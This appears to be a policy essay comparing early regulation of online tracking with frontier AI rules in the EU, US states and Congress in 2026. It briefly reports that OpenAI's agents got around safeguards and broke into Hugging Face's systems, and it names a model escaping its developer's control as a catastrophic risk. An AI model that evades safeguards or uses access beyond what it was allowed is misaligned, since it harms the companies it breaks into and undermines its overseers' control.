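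The reliance on individual consent explains less of the cookie banner's failure than critics often suggest. Apple's tracking prompt also asks for consent, but far fewer people seem to agree to it than to manipulative banners. The results of asking for consent depend heavily on whether the company that writes the question profits when people agree.

Apple blocked third-party cookies in its browser and Google did not. The best explanation is that Google depended more on advertising revenue. The British competition regulator restrained Google's plan to block the cookies and not Apple's, which complicates the comparison. But Chrome had accepted them for more than a decade before the regulator became involved.

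No two cases differ only in how late the decision came. The closest comparison is between two decisions by Microsoft, which ignored the IETF's default in 1997 but adopted a weaker version in 2001, when the advertising industry was larger. If lateness were decisive, Microsoft should have adopted the default in 1997 and ignored it in 2001. However, the dot-com crash may have made the later decision easier, and false labels soon made Microsoft's default ineffective.

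The revenue incentive of whoever controls the default therefore seems to explain the most about these cases. A law can overcome that incentive if regulators enforce it. Late regulation explains less by itself, but it probably made the other problems worse. In 2001, advertisers helped turn the Parliament's proposed consent rule into a right to refuse. In 1995, there was hardly an online advertising industry to oppose such a rule.

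### How much ten cases can show

This ranking is a judgement, because ten cases are too few to separate five explanations with much confidence. The cases also influenced one another. Global Privacy Control copied the basic design of Do Not Track, and Google, Apple and Microsoft appear repeatedly. All ten cases come from one industry, in which the disputed practice earned companies money. A rule against a practice that companies could give up without losing much money might have fared much better.

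Hindsight also affects which cases people study. They study the cookie because tracking became a huge business and a lasting controversy. An early rule that prevented a problem would attract much less attention, and so would an early warning about a harm that never arrived. ITIF compares criticism of social media companies' past decisions to "Monday morning quarterback" advice, which is easy to give once the outcome is known. The cookie engineers made their prediction in advance, but a fair test of early warnings would also have to count the ones that proved wrong.

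No country required browsers to refuse third-party cookies while the industry was small, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. The Clinton administration came closest in June 2000, when it banned cookies from federal websites unless there was a compelling need for them. But those sites did not depend on advertising, so we can learn little from the ban about how a commercial web would have developed under the same rule.

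### The five claims about timing

**Rules cost less before an industry depends on a practice.** The evidence supports this, at least for total cost. Meta's estimate of what Apple's changes would cost it in 2022 was more than 300 times DoubleClick's entire revenue in 1997. This comparison overstates the advantage of acting early a little, because DoubleClick might have lost a larger share of its revenue than Meta expected to lose. More importantly, the early rule was not adopted even though it would have cost little, and Apple made its changes despite the high cost to Meta. Callander's race between regulators and a growing interest group describes the later European fights better than the one in 1997. The advertising networks had little political power then, and they got the result they wanted because browser makers shared their interest.

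**Good early rules persist, but only if somebody can enforce them.** COPPA's parental consent requirement has lasted since 1998 and has bound companies that did not exist when Congress passed it. The IETF's default was arguably the better privacy rule, but it never took effect. One clear success is weak evidence, and COPPA has lasted partly because few politicians want to weaken protection for children.

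**Badly designed early rules persist too.** The evidence for this is stronger, but it has less to do with the rules being early. Europe's consent rule arrived when advertisers already relied on tracking, and it has still proved very hard to replace. COPPA allows a closer comparison, because its list of protected information, its age limit and its actual-knowledge test all date from the same period. Only the list, which the FTC could amend, has improved. How long a flaw lasts seems to depend more on who can correct it than on when lawmakers made it.

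**Making no rule lets industry practice become the norm.** Of the five claims, this one has the best support. Netscape's 1994 default reappeared in the advertising networks' principles of 2000, and the federal law the FTC requested that year would probably have accepted it too. European governments may soon do something similar with AI. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that developers often rely on legitimate interests, a disputed legal basis, to train models on personal data without consent, and that the Council's October position would write that basis into the GDPR. But an industry norm need not be permanent. Apple and Mozilla abandoned third-party tracking cookies though no law required it, because they could please their users with little harm to their own businesses.

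**Rules did become better informed over time, but much of the knowledge came from trying rules out.** Researchers could not have measured how people respond to consent banners before websites had to show them. Privacy advocates learned from the failure of Do Not Track that a signal needs legal force, and the Commission responded to the banner's faults by proposing a signal that websites would have to obey. Regulators learned much less about which rules work in the years when Washington gave the industry more time, because no binding rule covered adults and so there were no effects to observe.

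The case for waiting also depends on lawmakers using what they learn. By 2026, European governments had seven years of experiments showing that the design of a consent banner can determine whether users consent. Yet they removed the proposed alternative to banners from their text, and some asked for another study.

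## Frontier AI rules and industry practices at the end of 2026

The European Union and three American states have binding rules for the most capable AI models, while Congress has only proposals. The laws mostly require developers to write a safety plan, publish it and report serious incidents. Several developers had already written such plans voluntarily. Advertising has also reached AI assistants, and for now the companies that run them choose the defaults.

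### What a compute threshold catches

Most of these laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to a model. Engineers estimate a model's training computation by multiplying its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on, and then by six, which is roughly how many operations each parameter needs per token.

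Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10^25 operations, and California's threshold is 10^26. This model would fall under the EU's strictest duties, but it would fall under California's duties only if its developer used about four times as much computation.

### The European Union's AI Act

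The AI Act became law in 2024. Since August 2025 it has required every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document how it built the model, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new law. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

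A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but developers that refuse still have the same legal duties. By contrast, an advertising network that left the NAI no longer had to follow its rules.

The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict a model's sale. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Europe's cookie rules achieved little until regulators began to impose fines, so the effect of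 the AI rules depends heavily on how the AI Office uses these powers.

The AI part of the Digital Omnibus did not change this timetable. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It moved the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

### From California's veto to three state laws

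SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have gone further than the state's present law. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors, and they would have been exposed to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics warned that the threshold could become obsolete, covering routine work while missing smaller models with dangerous abilities.

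Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe but wanted a solution informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened the working group that wrote the California report on frontier AI.

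A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on the group's recommendations. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and amended it to resemble California's more closely.

| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Scope | Models presumed risky above 10^25 operations | Models above 10^26; fuller duties for developers with revenue over $500 million a year | Models above 10^26 from developers with revenue over $500 million a year |
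| Main duty | Test models and reduce systemic risks | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
| Review | Commission can change the threshold | State agency recommends updated definitions every year | New office reports every year |

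In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass a frontier AI safety law. The law, SB 315, requires independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must also let employees report concerns anonymously and give those employees monthly updates on the company's response. The law bars Illinois cities from writing their own rules for frontier models.

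The three laws otherwise share nearly identical definitions and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism" and has endorsed it as the basis of a national standard. A company that must comply in California gains little from fighting a similar law in Illinois, and copies of one law are easier to follow than fifty different ones.

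The states may also agree because their laws require companies to change so little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares state bills up to June, finds that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. The privacy law that the FTC requested in 2000 would similarly have largely written into law the opt-out that advertising networks already offered.

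Websites could avoid FTC enforcement by publishing no privacy policy. SB 53 closes the equivalent gap for large AI developers by requiring them to publish a safety framework and penalising them for departing from it. But it lets them decide which risks are too great to accept. A developer with a vague framework will find it easier to comply than one that makes precise promises.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is reasonable, provided that somebody later uses the published information to improve the rules. The FTC's website surveys showed disclosure improving for years without leading to a law on tracking.

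### The June draft and its three-year limit

President Donald Trump has opposed separate state AI laws, and his December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't override state law by itself, so the main dispute in Congress has become preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In early June 2026, Trump signed another order, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

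Days later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft's main safety duties covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and could have been fined up to $1 million a day for violations.

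*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes a draft under which outside auditors would check whether a developer complied with the rules. Licensed "independent verification organizations" would judge whether the developer's safety plan reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would run the system. The draft authorised $100 million a year for the center, which was receiving $15 million.

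Under the draft, state attorneys general would have shared enforcement with the federal government, which Trahan's office compared to COPPA, the children's privacy law. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop models, though they could still have regulated how people and businesses use them. The draft would have overridden a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated images, sound and video.

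Trahan's office said that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" rather than preempted, but Roll Call found no such distinction in the draft. The draft's preemption would have expired after three years, forcing Congress to revisit the subject.

Even so, Brad Carson, a former congressman and president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that states had protected people for two decades while Congress stalled on technology. The history of online privacy partly supports him, since California gave legal force to a preference signal and Congress did not. LawAI judged the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it unchanged, and wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

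### H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any computation the developer later uses to modify them. It divides developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, and each tier has all the duties of the previous one plus additional ones.

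| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

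Under the June draft, a well-funded company with no sales could have trained a frontier model without having any obligations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary that had called this the "Ilya loophole", notes that the new lowest tier closes it because that tier has no revenue test. The commentary estimates that about five companies would fall into the top tier.

The auditor and the verifier would do different jobs. If a developer's framework required ten tests before release and the developer ran all ten, the auditor would report that the developer had kept its promise. The verifier would judge whether ten tests were enough, and could recommend more. TRUSTe had no comparable power to judge whether the advertising networks' opt-out protected people.

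The bill considers protection acceptable if it is enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control.

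The developer would choose and hire its own verifier. The bill includes measures to limit the resulting conflict of interest. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the industry, and they could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe. They would also send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. But they would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster involving a model they had assessed.

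Americans for Responsible Innovation complain that the bill leaves the decision to release a dangerous model with its developer. That is mostly true, because no one would have to approve a release in advance. But a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, first by a provisional order lasting up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day and, if wilful, lead to up to ten years in prison.

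These orders would also prevent the rest of the federal government, including the President, from restricting a developer's model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

A Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could lower the compute threshold, just as only Congress can change COPPA's age limit.

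The biggest change from June concerns state law. The new preemption clause covers fewer subjects: disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. States could still regulate the use of AI systems and protect children from being harmed by them. But the clause has no expiry date.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also points out that preemption would begin immediately, while the system of verifiers could take years to build. The bill's deadlines support this concern. Developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and very large ones would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one with room for new clients. The preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations", and a court might have to decide whether that includes duties in existing laws.

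The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte defends a uniform standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The three state laws differ little so far, but the differences could grow if states begin to disagree. Companies want Congress to prevent this, but the states want to remain free to set their own rules.

### The November plans

House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that H.R. 9925 was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced and lists no later action.

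On 19 November a second bipartisan group proposed a different approach to state AI laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the planned SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, bring in outside reviewers, and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling", because states could adopt stronger protections. The other sponsors are Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat.

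The same day, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

| | June draft | H.R. 9925, July | SAFE AI Act outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who administers or enforces it | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general | Federal government, with civil penalties |
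| Stronger state laws on frontier development | Preempted | Preempted on three subjects | Preserved |
| Expiry or review | Preemption ends after three years | No expiry; thresholds reviewed every two years | Sponsors say it will adapt as technology changes |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

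The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Safety plans and the right to redact

The companies' own safety frameworks predate the laws. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about eight months. Each framework lists dangerous capabilities to test for, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, and safeguards to add when a model reaches them.

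Companies can also rewrite these plans. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. According to Time, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify important changes to their plans, but doesn't forbid weakening them.

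Outside evaluation is less settled. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

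Some redaction is necessary because a report on how a model could help make a weapon should not include the instructions. But readers cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. H.R. 9925 would let companies redact public reports for similar reasons, but the government would see the full verification report, and federal and state officials could have excessive redactions reviewed. An overseer that answers to no one outside the industry may disclose less over time, as TRUSTe did in its reports on complaints.

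Developers are also deciding whether the written reasoning that models produce before they answer will stay readable enough for people to monitor.

The sponsors of the three state laws now want companies to go beyond what those laws require. In September 2026, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked leading developers for an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up. According to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, the request followed reports that OpenAI's agents had got around safeguards and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such a pact would be self-regulation, but with outside checks that the advertising networks never accepted.

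### Advertising in AI assistants

Sanders and Schneier predicted in 2024 that chatbots would face the same commercial pressure as the web. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan.

Under the terms OpenAI announced at launch, labelled ads appear below ChatGPT's answers and do not influence them. Advertisers do not see conversations, and ads do not appear beside sensitive subjects such as health or politics. OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the current conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has interacted with. Users can turn off personalisation, and those on the free plan can also turn off ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

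ChatGPT's ads combine the web's two kinds of advertising, contextual and behavioural. An ad for trail shoes is contextual if it appears below an answer about a trail-running plan. It is behavioural if it appears the next day below a pasta recipe because of the earlier chat. Personalisation is on unless the user turns it off, as third-party cookies were in Netscape's browser.

Meta offers less choice. Since 16 December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Users can adjust their ad preferences, but the only way to opt out of this use of their chats is not to use the assistant. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, sexual orientation or politics to target ads. At launch the policy did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or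 South Korea.

The rules that reformers fought over for thirty years would do little about OpenAI's or Meta's system. Neither company needs a third-party cookie to learn that someone wants trail shoes, because the person tells them, so a browser that blocks such cookies makes no difference. Global Privacy Control mainly stops a company from passing data to others, not from using its own chat records. In Europe, however, the GDPR does apply to those records.

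Chats can also reveal more than page visits. An ad server could infer from a log that browser 7301 was interested in running, but a chat may show that the user took up running after a divorce and worries about money. An exclusion for sensitive subjects helps only if the company's software detects them.

An AI assistant can also be ad-free by default. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep ads out of its assistant, Claude. The promise cost Anthropic little because it earns its money mainly from subscriptions and business customers, and it could withdraw the promise later.

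The state frontier laws and H.R. 9925 deal with catastrophic risk and set no default for advertising. H.R. 9925 would let states set one through their privacy and consumer protection laws, as long as they did not regulate how developers build, test or release models.

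## Whether to regulate frontier AI now or wait

A few companies set the defaults for everyone else in frontier AI, as they did in online advertising in 1997, and this favours early rules. But the timing is harder to judge for AI, because its developers already earn far more than the advertising networks did, the technology changes much faster, and some of the harm it could do would be permanent.

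### How far the comparison with advertising holds

| | Online tracking, 1997 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the defaults | Two browser makers | About five large developers, plus anyone who modifies a downloadable model |
| Revenue | $30.6 million at DoubleClick | $100 billion a year at OpenAI and Anthropic together |
| Could people undo the harm? | Mostly | Not all of it |
| Could people see the harm? | They could see the tracking but no victims | Tests reveal some dangers in advance; other harms appear only in use |
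| Speed of change | The cookie hardly changed for decades | Models beat a weakly defended test network in April and a much harder one by December |

A regulator can watch the five largest AI developers more easily than millions of websites. But some developers let anyone download their models, and in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. A rule for those five developers does not control what someone else does with a downloaded copy.

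The revenue figure, from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), is more than 370 times what advertisers spent on the whole internet in 1996. Some AI rules could still be early if revenue doesn't yet depend on the practices they govern. Developers earn money by selling access to better and better models, so their income would be threatened by a rule that delayed each new model for months, but hardly by a duty to publish a safety plan. Companies began using chats to choose ads only in December 2025, so a rule about the default for such ads might still come early.

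A browser update could have ended most online tracking, but nobody could recall the data that companies had already copied. A developer can likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded or stolen, and no later rule can undo a successful attack on a hospital's computers. Habits can be hard to reverse too. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) suggests that schools may be unable to give up language models even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

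Some AI dangers are easier to see in advance than the harms of online tracking were, because testers can ask a model to attack a simulated network and watch what it does. Harm from an assistant that nudges people towards an advertiser's product would be hard to foresee, as the harms of tracking were. Users may never notice the nudging, and no test before release would show how millions of them respond over several years.

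### Eight months of cyber tests

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. The hardest used a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it. By 1 December two other OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

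Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer". The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computation, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The testers had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore measures what the models can do, but is much weaker evidence of what a member of the public could do with the versions on sale.

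Forecasters have mostly been surprised in the same direction. Todd, who writes about AI, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
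| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an important open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Hundreds solved by October 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, were among the furthest off. But most forecasters have so far been right to expect little effect on employment and economic output. The surprises were also largest in areas such as mathematics, where a computer or an expert can check the answer. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that AI agents had written.

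Some forecasts also overestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

The speed of change in AI is a reason both to wait and to regulate now. Detailed rules go out of date sooner, but a government that waits for harm has less time to respond. The cookie engineers took fourteen months to publish their standard, and the technology it described was still in use when they finished. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026.

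### The case for waiting

*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) makes the fullest case for delay. It argues that lawmakers are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long, because good policy comes from experience. Its examples are mostly bad rules that were adopted. A fair count would also include failures to adopt rules in time, and Netscape's cookie default shows that the effects of those failures can last too.

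They also argue that statutes are "sticky" because, once a law exists, companies organise their business around it and the firms that sell compliance services defend it. Europe's cookie banners fit this description well. But some laws are much easier to correct than others. The FTC, for example, could add to the list of information that COPPA protects, but it could not raise the age limit. The risk of stickiness is therefore as good a reason to let an agency amend a rule as to have no rule.

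Dickinson and Frazier would accept temporary laws with compulsory reviews, but doubt that politicians will write them. Recent events in Congress partly support their doubt. The June draft of a federal AI law would have preempted state laws for only three years, but the bill its sponsors introduced in July had no such limit.

A stronger argument for waiting is that AI keeps changing in ways the rules did not anticipate. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) points out that the AI Act the Commission proposed in 2021 runs to more than 100 pages and never mentions large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models, based partly on how much computation was used to train them. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it reason for longer before it answers,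 which a threshold for training computation does not capture.

Leicht wrote *A Moving Target* in 2025, the day after the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI rules. He welcomed the vote, but said that nobody yet knew enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively, or even to decide whether to regulate models, finished products or the companies that make them. He still supported reporting duties and outside testing, which are useful whichever technical approach wins and help governments learn which one that is.

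However, regulators can sometimes replace outdated rules quickly. In November 2022 China issued rules for "deep synthesis" services, which produce artificial text, images and sound. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, and the rules soon looked inadequate. *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) treats this as a warning about how quickly AI rules become obsolete. But China's new rules for generative AI took effect the following August. Congress would struggle to match that speed, because a Chinese agency can revise its rules without winning over a divided legislature. The European Commission is better placed than Congress because it can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law.

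Dickinson and Frazier also worry that one large market's regulatory mistakes can affect everyone. California's fire-safety rule for furniture in effect became a national standard, and people only later understood how the flame-retardant chemicals that manufacturers used to meet it harmed people's health. The same can happen with AI, because a developer may prefer to train and test one model for all its customers. But companies don't always treat every market the same way. Meta left the European Union out when it began using AI chats to target ads.

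The advertising cases support the argument that a duty no agency can enforce leads companies to file paperwork without protecting people. Under Microsoft's P3P default, companies benefited from false privacy labels because nobody checked them. Similarly, an AI regulator gains little from a safety report it can't understand. Hiring expert staff before a duty begins could therefore justify a short delay, but not an indefinite one, since an agency with no duties to enforce has little reason to hire experts.

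Finally, Dickinson and Frazier believe that courts can deal with most harms under existing law. If an AI system defames someone or causes an accident, a judge can ask whether its developer was careless or its design was defective. Lawsuits also uncover facts and let general principles develop. Bryan and Teodoridis say that economic theory also supports liability after the fact over restrictions in advance when the technology is uncertain.

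Liability works less well for harms that are very large or hard to trace. A developer cannot compensate for damage that exceeds everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to avoid such damage. Courts would not have solved the cookie problem in 1997, because nobody could name a person whom tracking had injured. Dickinson and Frazier accept temporary, targeted statutes for new risks to society as a whole, and Bryan and Teodoridis accept advance restrictions for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. An AI attack on a company network now seems to meet that description, so even these critics' positions allow some rules on frontier AI.

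### The case for acting early

The strongest argument for regulating before the facts are settled is Callander's warning that a growing industry gains the power to block rules. He points to cryptocurrency companies, which became the largest political contributors of the 2024 US election cycle. The AI industry is already much richer than the early advertising networks were. A government that could pass a modest safety law today might be unable to in five years.

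The risk of irreversible harm makes regulation more urgent. If the early evidence of a danger is a successful attack, waiting to learn from it may allow too much harm. Leicht, arguing for caution, similarly concedes that a technical advance could raise what models can do almost overnight, so figures on jobs, growth or accidents might show the need for a rule only after the most dangerous period had begun.

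Regulating frontier AI may also be easier now than later because few companies develop it. If equally capable models become cheap to train, a government will have to supervise many more companies. Current rules for frontier AI can still bind the companies that matter most, which the IETF's standard could not do.

Nuclear power provides the best evidence against regulating too soon. In the 1950s engineers studied dozens of reactor designs. By 1962, according to Bryan and Teodoridis, the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Reactors cooled by ordinary water came to dominate worldwide, though experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for efficiency or safety. Engineers are only now reviving some of the alternatives.

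The same could happen with AI. Bryan and Teodoridis note growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to control and understand, in which case a limit on size could block safer models. Callander adds that the first successful companies can lobby for standards that suit their own technology and shut out later rivals. Regulating early therefore does not ensure that a rule serves the public. But the reactor rules were harmful largely because they favoured particular designs. A requirement to test any new model for its ability to break into networks would not restrict how developers build the model.

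Early rules can also delay benefits, including safer products. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. When a rule keeps a useful technology off the market, the harm is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people the technology would have helped.

### Positions between acting and waiting

Many writers reject the choice between one comprehensive law now and no law until later. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, calls this choice a fallacy, because a government can regulate, learn and then change its rules. The essay also denies that doing nothing is neutral. But it warns just as strongly against confident lawmaking, recounting that when steam trains were new, officials worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20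 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding boilers.

This advice is sensible but hard to follow. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that institutions tend to prefer stability and that rules usually persist even when there is evidence against them, as Europe's cookie rule has. A promise to learn and adjust does little unless somebody has the duty to review the evidence and the power to change the rule.

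Kapoor and colleagues take a different middle position. They expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast the effects arrive. For instance, drug discovery may speed up while clinical trials still take years. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles and people who assume existing institutions cannot change. They think slowing change "can buy valuable time", but that preserving the status quo should not become a goal in itself. They want governments to reform institutions and make society resilient enough to withstand attacks and accidents even if dangerous models are widely available.

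If organisations adopt AI gradually in areas such as medicine and hiring, lawmakers have more time to write rules for those uses. This argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker does not need to retrain a workforce or pass a clinical trial. A company that has to test and install security updates may well move more slowly than its attacker. That makes resilience more important, and it makes relying on slow adoption for safety risky.

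### A two-period model of the choice

A simple model helps show which of these disagreements matter most. Suppose a government must decide whether to restrict a practice before it knows whether the practice is harmful, and everyone finds out after one period. The numbers below are invented and could stand for any unit of loss.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the practice proves harmful | 0.3 |
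| H | Harm done in the meantime if there is no rule | 100 |
| k | Cost of introducing the rule early | 10 |
| K | Cost of introducing the rule late | 40 |
| B | Benefits lost in the meantime under an early rule | 10 |
| R | Cost of repealing a rule that proves unnecessary | 20 |

If the government acts now, it pays to introduce the rule and loses some benefits. If the practice turns out to be harmless, it also has to repeal the rule:

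Expected cost of acting now = k + B + (1 − p)R

If the government waits, it pays nothing when the practice is harmless. When the practice is harmful, society suffers the harm and then pays the higher price of a late rule:

Expected cost of waiting = p(H + K)

With the values in the table, the expected cost of acting is 10 + 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 34, which is lower than the expected cost of waiting, 0.3 × 140 = 42. If repeal costs 40 instead of 20, the expected cost of acting rises to 48, and waiting has the lower expected cost.

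The two options cost the same when p equals (k + B + R) / (H + K + R), so the model also shows how likely harm must be before early action pays:

| Harm in the meantime | Cost of repeal | Acting now | Waiting | Acting is cheaper if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
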